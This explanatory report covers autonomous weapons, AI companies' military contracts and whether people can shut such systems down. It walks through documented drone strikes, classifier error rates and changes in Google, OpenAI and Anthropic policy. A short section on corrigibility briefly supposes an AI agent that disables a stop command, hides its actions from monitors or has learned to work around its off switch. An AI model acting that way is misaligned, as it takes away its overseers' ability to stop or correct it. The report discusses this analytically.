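# Commercial AI developers, autonomous weapons and the ability to shut systems down

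## Autonomous weapons, AI developers and the meaning of shutdown control

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have had simple ones for a long time: a mine fits the description. The involvement of AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models, is newer. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to four of them, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons or in mass domestic surveillance. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department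 of War; "the Pentagon" means the same body.)

Some critics worry about losing control of AI weapons as well as about the killing itself. In *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control*, published on the website of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) warned that people may soon be unable to understand or control the AI weapons they develop. This fear combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence. It also depends on what "control" means, since people can stop a machine in more than one way.

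### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department dropped "human" when it reissued the policy. The change is smaller than it looks because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

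The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition and adds how such a weapon works. Someone switches it on. From then on its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile". The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. None of this requires AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines, some ship-defence guns, the systems that shoot down incoming projectiles and certain loitering munitions, which are drones that circle with a warhead until they find something to dive into. (The Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive.)

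Three other kinds of military technology look similar but fall outside the definition. One is the remotely piloted drone, because a person steers the aircraft, chooses the target and fires, even if from far away.

Homing missiles are harder to classify because they steer themselves after launch, and some find their target only in flight. The Pentagon still calls them semi-autonomous if a person selected the target and crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will detect only that target when it switches on. The classification depends on how specific the person's choice was. A crew that fires a missile at a particular formation of enemy tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while a crew that sends the same missile over a valley to hit any tank of a certain model it finds there is using an autonomous one.

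Software that only recommends targets is also outside the definition. It may sort images or rank sites, but a person decides and a separate weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore excludes these "decision support systems" from the scope of its paper.

Governments have not settled how far that last exclusion reaches, which matters a good deal for AI developers. On 4 September 2026 a United Nations group of government experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argued that the new wording may cover much more. In a networked force, one sensor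 captures data, an analytical program processes it, and the output feeds a weapon somewhere else. Read literally, the description could make the program part of the weapon because it can contribute to the strike. The group's chair said the new phrase meant the same as the old one. If Sari is right, a general-purpose model that sifts intelligence in a data centre could be part of an autonomous weapon at some times and not others, depending on what else the network connects it to.

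The description is not yet binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a treaty conference in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is unsettled. The American vocabulary is also disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to it, arguing that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

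### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate instead describes a person's place in the "loop" that runs from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person vetoes it. With a human out of the loop, nobody has a part in the attack after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories, placing the human in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on the loop for operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and out of the loop for other autonomous weapons. This is an interpretation, since "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy was reissued in 2023. The match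 is especially loose for homing missiles, because a person approves the attack before launch and it may then be impossible to call off.

*HAROP* (2025), a sales brochure from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes the Harop, a loitering munition that can search an area for up to nine hours without prior intelligence, locate and identify targets, and plan its own attack route. The brochure calls the attack itself "man-in-the-loop" and says remote controllers can abort it. It documents what IAI offers, not how any army has used the Harop.

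The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm Gatling gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft close to a warship, is the standard example of a weapon with a human on the loop. The US Navy built such guns for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times" (Kunstmann, 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*). In automatic mode, a computer program identifies threats, opens fire and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. A sailor can intervene, but may have little time to do so when a missile is seconds away.

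The best-documented recent case of a human out of the loop is a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none in the group of about six was transmitting. Inside, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that cost a few hundred dollars, with terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of target the software could recognize. According to their reconstruction, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, and the software picked out a target on the approach, such as propane tanks. The Insider reported that the drone then failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

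The investigators were Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The newspaper's reporters examined two similar wrecks, but the article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Someone could also argue that this was an elaborate homing missile, since a person chose the gas station. That argument looks weak if the software was searching for any propane tank it could recognize, because a type of object is not a target that a person has selected.

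The Zaporizhzhia strike was probably not the first of its kind. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has likely fielded another fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which also has no parts for operator control. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer said that ten autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a one-off test two years earlier. Such cases remain exceptions. According to the ICRC, people supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and armed forces use most of them where no civilians are present. The Zaporizhzhia strike had no such supervision and took place where civilians were present.

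A weapon's place in this scheme can also depend on its settings. The Phalanx has a manual mode, in which it recommends firing and a sailor pulls the trigger. IAI sells a 50 kg loitering munition with man-in-the-loop or fully autonomous operation "as an option". An inspector who examined only the hardware of such a weapon could not tell whether a person had approved a given strike.

### Models, weights, agents and fine-tuning

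The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone and the products of companies like Anthropic are both called "AI" but have little else in common. A few terms make the difference clear.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its outputs suit the task. The weights distinguish one model from another. Anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough computers can run the model, whether or not the company that trained it approves. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights secret and let customers send requests to the model over a network.

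A frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can summarize reports, write software, answer questions about images and draft plans, and it normally needs servers in a data centre. The drone's computer was far too small to run such a model. The drone's software only had to navigate and recognize a few kinds of object.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. A developer might fine-tune a general model on military documents so that it handles their jargon or stops refusing questions about weapons. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights and can cause unintended changes in how it responds on subjects outside the examples.

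An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work on a task over many steps with little supervision. The model chooses a step, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. An agent can therefore act on the computers its tools can reach, possibly including those that people would use to stop it.

### Four kinds of shutdown control

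Shutdown control is people's ability to abort a system's action, switch the system off or withdraw it from service, and have that decision take effect. It consists of four abilities, which different people hold and which fail for different reasons.

The first is an operator's ability to abort an attack under way. This requires a working communications link, a control that stops the weapon, and enough time to use it. IAI's Harop has such a control. The company also makes the Harpy, an older munition that seeks out and attacks radars. *HARPY* (2025) advertises it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", and lists no abort function.

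A commander can also withdraw a system from service by grounding the drones or taking the software off the network. That requires authority and, in practice, a replacement. When Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products in 2026, he allowed up to six months for the transition. This did not require Claude's cooperation, but six months is a long time to withdraw a system that has become dangerous. The Pentagon's principles for AI call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended ways.

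Third, a supplier may be able to cut off a model it has sold, depending largely on where the weights are. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can close the customer's account. If the model runs on military computers that the developer cannot reach, the developer may still have rights under its contract but cannot shut the model off. With a published open-weight model, the developer has neither contractual rights nor a way to shut it off.

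The last ability depends on the model. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. An agent would not be corrigible if it disabled a stop command to finish its task or hid its actions from the people monitoring it. "Resisting" here describes a system's behavior and does not imply that the system has feelings or a wish to survive.

The Zaporizhzhia drone shows that these forms of control can exist separately. It had no antenna, so its operator could not abort the attack once the drone was in the air, though Russian commanders could have stopped launching drones of that type at any time. Nvidia made the computer but had no connection to the drone, so it could not have switched it off in flight. Nothing suggests that the software resisted anyone, and a program that looks for propane tanks has no means of noticing that someone is trying to stop it. The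 drone could not be recalled because it had no communication link, not because its software lacked corrigibility. The opposite case is an agent in a data centre that has a well-designed off switch but runs on a model that has learned to work around it.

### The worry as four claims

Stated in full, the fear that military work by AI developers is producing machines that people cannot stop contains four claims:

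1. AI developers work for armed forces.
2. Some of that work serves autonomous killing.
3. Such use weakens at least one of the four kinds of shutdown control.
4. The weakness would carry over to more capable systems.

The first question is factual, and the evidence is clear. It includes the 2025 contracts and Anthropic's own account of how the Pentagon and other security agencies use its models, including for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

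The second question is also factual, but much of the evidence is secret. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, within autonomous weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Press reports say that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, which is evidence of military use but not of autonomous killing. The Pentagon's request to use models for "all lawful purposes" shows that it wanted to keep the option open, but not that anyone has built such a weapon. "Serves" is also vague. A model might run inside a weapon, write the weapon's software, or supply analysis to a network that includes one, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the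 others.

The third claim mixes the two kinds of question. Someone with enough access could check whether a drone has an antenna or whose servers hold a model's weights. But finding out whether training a model for military work makes it less corrigible requires experiments, and anyone who applies the results to a classified system has to infer that it resembles the systems tested.

The fourth is entirely inference because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. It is also weaker for some kinds of control than for others. Leaving the antenna off a drone is a design choice that has no effect on how the next language model behaves. A disposition that a model acquires in training is more likely to carry over, because developers often build new models from older ones or train them by similar methods. A weakness could also persist through institutions if an armed force grew used to weapons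 without an abort control and stopped asking for one.

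## How an autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks a target

An autonomous weapon carries out an attack in a series of steps: sensing, detection, classification, tracking, the decision to attack, terminal guidance and damage assessment. Engineers divide these steps differently in different weapons, and in many designs a single neural network does both detection and classification. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early mistake often persists to the end.

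### One engagement, step by step

Suppose that a crew launches a small drone with a camera, a cheap onboard computer and a warhead, and programs it to search a stretch of road for tanks. (The drone is imaginary, though it resembles several in use in Ukraine.)

In the sensing stage, a camera captures a stream of images, perhaps 30 a second. Later stages cannot recover what the camera missed. Fog, darkness, glare and mud on the lens all degrade the images, but distance matters most. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a seven-metre tank seen from the side is about 39 pixels long at 300 metres, 12 at one kilometre and 6 at two kilometres. A longer lens would show more detail but cover less ground.

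In detection, software marks the places in each image that may contain something of interest, usually with a box and a score. It can miss a tank under a net, or draw a box around a shadow or a hay bale. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that the range at which drones recognize targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions.

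Classification gives the image inside each box a score for every category the software was trained on, such as 0.81 for "tank" and 0.12 for "truck". These categories describe how things look. "Person" can be a category, but "combatant" is a legal status that may depend on what the person is doing, and a truck full of refugees can look just like one full of soldiers. The software may treat an object outside its categories as background or give it the label of whatever it most resembles.

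Tracking links the boxes from one image to the next to produce a path, with a position and speed. It fails when the tank passes behind trees, or when two vehicles cross and the software follows the wrong one. Manufacturers and officers in Ukraine told CSIS that fast-moving and camouflaged targets were still hard to track.

A program can decide whether to attack with a few comparisons. It checks the category, the score and the track against limits that the crew set before launch, such as an area, a time window and a minimum score, and then attacks, keeps looking or gives up. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person makes this decision. In an autonomous one, the program can classify everything correctly and still attack when it should not, for example because the tank's crew is surrendering and nothing in the inputs represents surrender.

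Terminal guidance, which soldiers in Ukraine call the "last mile", turns the target's tracked position into steering commands many times a second until impact. Wind, obstacles or a lock that slips onto the background can make it fail. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that the Zaporizhzhia drone crashed into a wall on its way to the gas station. It failed either at this stage or earlier, while it was still navigating.

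Damage assessment uses images taken after a strike to estimate what the weapon hit. A drone that explodes on impact can't take these images, so another drone or a satellite has to take them. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, Ukraine uses AI to analyse damage in satellite data and drone footage. A burnt decoy can look like a destroyed tank, though, and images from above rarely show who was inside a vehicle. If nobody assesses the damage, the people who train the weapon's classifier never learn about its mistakes.

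### What an error rate means in the field

The reliability of a classifier that is right 95% of the time depends on how many of the objects it classifies are targets.

Suppose a drone passes over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets, and its classifier is right 95% of the time on both targets and other objects. It flags 19 of the 20 targets and 49 of the other 980 objects, so 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28%, are correct. If the drone carries one warhead and dives at the first thing it flags, it has a 72% chance of hitting something other than a target.

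The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. All the numbers in this table are illustrative too.

| Case | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 targets among 1,000 objects, 95% accuracy | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 500 targets among 1,000 objects, 95% accuracy | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20 targets, stricter threshold (catches 80% of targets, wrongly flags 1% of the rest) | 16 | 10 | 62% |
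| 20 targets, unfamiliar scene, 80% accuracy | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| 20 targets and 20 convincing decoys, 95% accuracy | 19 | 68 | 22% |

As the second row shows, where a commander sends the weapon can matter more than its software. A mediocre classifier may do little harm to bystanders when used over an armoured column in open country, but over a town it would mostly flag things that are not targets. For 95% of alarms to be correct in the original example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand of the other objects.

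Requiring alarms in two consecutive images would cut the 49 false alarms to two or three if errors in separate images were independent. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the drone sees an object from nearly the same angle and in the same light each time, so a tractor that resembles a tank in one image will probably resemble one in the next.

Published error rates often leave out the information needed for this kind of calculation. One example is the rate reported for Lavender, an Israeli program that ranks residents of Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. Lavender falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because it produces lists for people to act on. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus essay that relies on +972 Magazine's reporting, says that the program listed over 37,000 people and that a check of a random sample found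 a 10% error rate. The essay does not say what the 10% is a share of. It is probably a share of the people listed, because 10% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents would be far more people than the list contained. If so, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and the figure doesn't measure how many militants the program missed.

The table's fourth row shows what happens when the scene differs from the training data. A classifier learns statistical patterns from examples. If most of the tanks in those examples stood in green fields, snow or a new kind of protective cage on the turret may lower its accuracy. Tests on images from the same collection as the training data will not reveal the problem. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Simulated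 images are cheap to produce, but they add another difference between the training data and the camera's images.

Decoys are harder to deal with because the enemy chooses them. A dummy tank that the classifier cannot distinguish from a real one will draw an attack about as often as a real one. The people CSIS interviewed were optimistic about handling decoys, and the study reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. That is plausible for decoys designed to fool people, but printed patterns can also make a classifier mislabel an object that any person would recognize. The study also reports that the models need constant new data from the battlefield as the enemy adapts. Ukrainian companies therefore train small models on small datasets, which they can update quickly.

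### Small models on the weapon and large models above it

The models that recognize tanks are much smaller than a frontier model. A drone's detector might have ten million weights, which take up 10 megabytes at one byte each, while a language model with 100 billion weights takes up 100 gigabytes at the same precision. A drone's onboard computer typically draws 10 to 60 watts. A server with eight data-centre chips is too heavy for a small drone to lift and can draw about 10 kilowatts, far more than the drone could supply.

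Large models are also too slow for the last seconds of an attack. A drone flying at 30 metres a second moves one metre between images if its detector processes 30 images a second. It would fly 90 metres while waiting three seconds for a language model's answer. Compact language models with a few billion weights fit on some onboard computers, but they are less capable and still poorly suited to steering.

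Language models are better suited to work before the attack that can tolerate a delay of seconds or minutes. An officer might say, "Search the tree line north of the bridge with six drones, and leave the road alone." A language model could turn this into a list of search areas, times, drone assignments and permitted target types, which ordinary software would check and transmit. It could also draft several plans for a commander to choose from. Its typical failures differ from those of a vision model. It may pick the wrong bridge, invent a coordinate or drop the instruction about the road, and one mistake would reach all six drones at once.

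A large model can also interpret images, so in principle it could classify targets from a data centre using video streamed from a drone. This would require a working link, and armed forces want autonomy on the drone largely because jamming breaks links.

A swarm is a group of drones that divide work among themselves without a pilot for each one. It needs software for assigning tasks and targets as well as for flying. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) distinguishes the AI that coordinates drones and distributes tasks from the narrower machine learning that identifies images, avoids collisions and locks onto a target. Neither requires a language model. Drones that can exchange short messages can coordinate much of their work with a rule such as "take the nearest target that no other drone has claimed".

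Drones may not need radio to coordinate as a group. Russia's V2U drones appear to coordinate using visual markings, according to a Ukrainian technical analysis that CSIS cites. Coordinating without radio would make the group hard to jam, but the people who launched it would also have no channel for calling it back.

CSIS described swarming in Ukraine as small-scale experiments in a March 2025 study and said that fully realized swarms did not yet exist. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* later summarized a Wall Street Journal report on a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. This is a modest kind of swarm. The account leaves unclear whether people had already chosen the target, in which case the drones would have chosen only the timing.

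There is less public evidence for language models in this planning role than for vision models on drones. Anthropic's models, for example, have been used for operational planning, but this does not show that a model has planned an attack by autonomous weapons. Russia seems to be concentrating on simpler tools. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* found that Russia has stopped prioritizing a single comprehensive automated command system and now focuses on tactical software for particular tasks.

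### Hit rates for terminal guidance

The best-known figures on how much AI guidance helps come from the March 2025 CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Crews then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a crew would need an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and between one and two at 75%.

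Nobody appears to have measured these rates in a published trial. The study relies on interviews with officials and with manufacturers, who sell the technology. It gives no sample size, conditions or list of drones. It also describes strikes as "three to four times more likely to succeed", but its own ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. "Success" is also imprecise, because Ukrainian forces expect such drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target.

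The direction of the effect is still believable. A piloted drone often loses its radio link close to the ground or near a jammer, when the pilot needs it most, and software that takes over at that moment should prevent many attacks from failing. Operators also need less skill. According to the study, they can learn to use such drones in 30 minutes to a day.

But these figures are almost no help in judging how well software selects targets, because a person had usually picked the target and the software only had to keep following it. A 75% success rate on targets chosen by people is compatible with any error rate on targets chosen by software. There seems to be no public hit rate for weapons that select their own targets.

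### Cases in which a weapon may have acted alone

To show that a weapon acted alone, an investigator has to establish that no person was steering it and that its software picked the target. Video of a drone hitting a truck proves neither, because a piloted drone would look the same. A powerful onboard computer is also weak evidence. Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia computer in an upgraded Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, and UNITED24 Media reported that it was "believed to" enable target recognition and terminal guidance. But the drone also had improved equipment for streaming video, so someone may have been watching. A missing antenna is not enough by itself, since a drone without one might be flying to preset coordinates. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* points out that people often call such pre-programmed machines "autonomous".

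The first case to attract wide attention came from Libya, where the government in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead. According to the panel, these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

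The key sentence in the panel's report groups the Kargu-2 with piloted drones and other munitions, and it gives no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 attack. This is less definite than *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, in which Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban, said the panel's report revealed the use of autonomous weapons. A news report in the AI Incident Database noted that the panel never explicitly said the autonomous weapons had killed anyone.

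The panel's sources for this part of its report were confidential military contacts, reporting by the UN mission, policy papers, its own analysis and social media commentary. The French military site Theatrum Belli objected that without equipment to intercept the drones' radio traffic, it is hard to see how anyone could know they were flying autonomously. The manufacturer says that the Kargu can also be flown manually. The panel did record that Turkey supplied the Kargu-2, so the weapon was present. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* refers to a "possible use", which matches the evidence better than the campaign's wording does.

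The evidence for the 2024 test near Bakhmut is a statement by a participant, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company made the ten quadcopters. He described a "Terminator Mode" in which, as AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones sent back no video and had no other link, which supports his claim that nobody was steering but also means that no record exists of what they saw or attacked. Tom's Hardware reports that piloted drones later counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck", but on a busy front line, other weapons could have killed them. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter because, according to Small Wars Journal, he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to change its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. However, he was describing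 something many people would condemn, which gives his account some credibility.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of Russia's V2U loitering munition in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) dates its first known combat use to February of that year, in the Sumy region. Captured examples had no parts for operator control and carried enough computing power to run recognition software. Analysts also inferred from how the drones behaved that they selected targets independently. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, although an outsider could easily check whether a wreck has a radio.

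The Zaporizhzhia strike is the best documented because the missing antennas, the radio silence and the code all suggest that no human was controlling the drone. Investigators could read the code because the Russians had not encrypted it, and Nvidia confirmed to Kramer that the computers in the two similar wrecks were its Jetson Orin model. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

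The drone hit a wall before it reached the gas station, so it is unclear whether its software had selected a target by then. The code shows what the software could recognize, but the only thing we can tell from the crash is that the drone was flying without a pilot. This evidence doesn't establish that a machine chose to kill three people. The drone was still an autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do once activated.

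Sources also differ somewhat on whether it was the first such case. In April 2026, CSIS wrote that Russia kept deploying the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told Kramer in August that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of civilian deaths. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries or undocumented deaths.

Ukrainian forces are also still testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. Meduza says there are no reports of deaths from attacks by these systems.

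Evidence from other recent wars is mostly about a different technology. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, a book on the autonomous weapons industry, call Gaza, Iran and Lebanon testing grounds for surveillance and targeting algorithms. The essay in Foreign Policy In Focus goes further, saying that the United States and Israel have begun to deploy weapons that are close to completely autonomous. But its main Israeli example, Lavender, ranks people, and others carry out the strikes. A person who approves such a list in seconds may exercise little judgement, but that differs from the problem of a drone that nobody can call back.

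### Whether such weapons could spare civilians

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons could make war less deadly for civilians comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who has made it since the 2000s. He argues that soldiers commit war crimes out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, which a machine does not feel. A robot also has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it has a clear view, when a frightened soldier might shoot first. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack before the weapon fires and blocks any that would violate coded rules. He supported a moratorium until research showed that weapons could do this, and he did not claim that existing ones could.

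A more modest argument compares autonomous weapons with other munitions instead of with soldiers. Kramer reports that some experts want to require future weapons to carry AI because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. A drone that turns away when it detects a bus would be better than a shell, even if it sometimes failed to detect one.

The strength of this argument depends on what the autonomous weapon replaces. It might well do better than an unguided shell or a landmine. A piloted drone would be harder to improve on, because a person is already looking through its camera and can break off the attack. In Ukraine, the alternative may vary from attack to attack. Where jamming makes piloted drones useless, it could be artillery or no attack at all.

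Critics of Arkin's proposal first object that a rule against attacking civilians works only if the software can correctly identify civilians. In the example of the 1,000 objects, a governor with flawless rules would still let through all 49 false alarms, because each would already be labeled "target". Defenders can reply that a careful army would limit such weapons to targets that are easy to recognize and rarely civilian, such as radars, warships or tanks. This is a good reply, but it applies only to a narrow class of weapons, most of which have existed for decades.

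Carrer and colleagues consider the civilian-protection argument a way to manage public concern. Some who make the argument may have that motive, but this doesn't affect whether they are right. Carrer and colleagues also distinguish older automatic weapons, which respond to a fixed stimulus such as pressure or heat, from AI systems, which interpret a scene and make a probabilistic guess about it. A weapon that can interpret a scene might recognize a school bus, which a mine cannot do, but its behavior is also harder for the commander who launches it to predict.

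Rights groups and the Red Cross told Kramer that autonomous weapons in effect leave robots to interpret international law. Supporters would say that the commander interprets the law when deciding to launch. But the commander can do this meaningfully only by predicting fairly well what the weapon will encounter and how it will react. This is realistic for a short flight over a known battlefield and much less so for a long search over a town.

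Even accurate software may not protect civilians, because software that could recognize and spare them could also be used to find and attack civilian objects. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia at gas-station pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. Near Bakhmut, according to the manufacturer, the instruction was to attack everything in the area.

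Two cases are too few to settle what a more scrupulous army would do. A proper test would compare civilian deaths per strike for autonomous and piloted weapons used against similar targets in similar places. No armed force is known to have published such a comparison.

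## What AI developers supply to armed forces

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI mostly sell armed forces access to large general-purpose models, not the small, specialised ones that guide drones in Ukraine. Until 2024 or 2025, several developers' policies ruled out some or all of this business.

### How company policies changed

In September 2017 Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI tools to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a programme that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. According to Fortune (2018), the contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to win government customers from Amazon and Microsoft. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract, writing that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). At least a dozen resigned.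 Greene then told staff that Google would not seek another contract after this one ran out in March 2019.

That June, Google published principles that included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". The list covered weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as well as surveillance that violated international norms. But Google said on the same page that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

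The "principal purpose" test suited 2018, when most AI products did one job, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single principal purpose. Google could probably have sold such a model to a military intelligence office without clearly breaking its pledge, although critics could have argued that helping to pick targets "directly facilitates" injury. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the protest left Google wary of any project for the US defence industry. That wariness lasted about four years. In December 2022, while the pledge was still in force, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

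OpenAI's usage policy was broader until 10 January 2024. It prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples (Biddle, 2024, *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*). The new policy dropped the second example. It told customers not to use the service "to harm yourself or others", and still prohibited developing or using weapons. A spokesperson told Army Technology, a trade news site, that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old wording allowed this. That was a fair reason to change the policy, but a narrow exception for cybersecurity would also have solved the problem. The new policy instead allowed all military work that did not involve harming people or developing or using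 weapons.

Meta followed in November 2024. Its usage policy for Llama, a family of open-weight models, had barred military uses, but the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

Anthropic sought defence work rather than refusing it at first and later giving way. In November 2024, it announced that it would supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies together with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon Web Services. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had "worked proactively" to get its models into the department. He said it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers.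 According to Amodei, Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

In February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue from its AI principles, as Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported. Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the new principles, does not mention dropping the weapons pledge. Google instead promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". It cited global competition as a reason and argued that democracies should lead in AI. A company can adopt that view in good faith, but the new principles let Google judge each weapon individually instead of holding it to a decision made in advance.

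In 2018 Google said it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or building custom ones, and it said much the same when it revised its AI principles in 2025. It drew this distinction again in April 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. A spokesperson said that giving access to existing models did not amount to developing custom ones for the military. More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had sent a letter urging the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse, and the company confirmed the deal a day later. Eight years earlier a protest had ended a contract worth a few million dollars, but by 2026 Google's Pentagon business was much larger and employees could no longer cite the weapons pledge, which the company had dropped.

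### What the Pentagon buys

The four awards of 2025, worth up to $200 million each, were the first large direct contracts between the Pentagon and this group of developers. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* dates OpenAI's award to June 2025, a month before the others, and describes one year of work on military healthcare, programme data analysis and cyber defence. Even the maximum is modest for companies of this size. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" just by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

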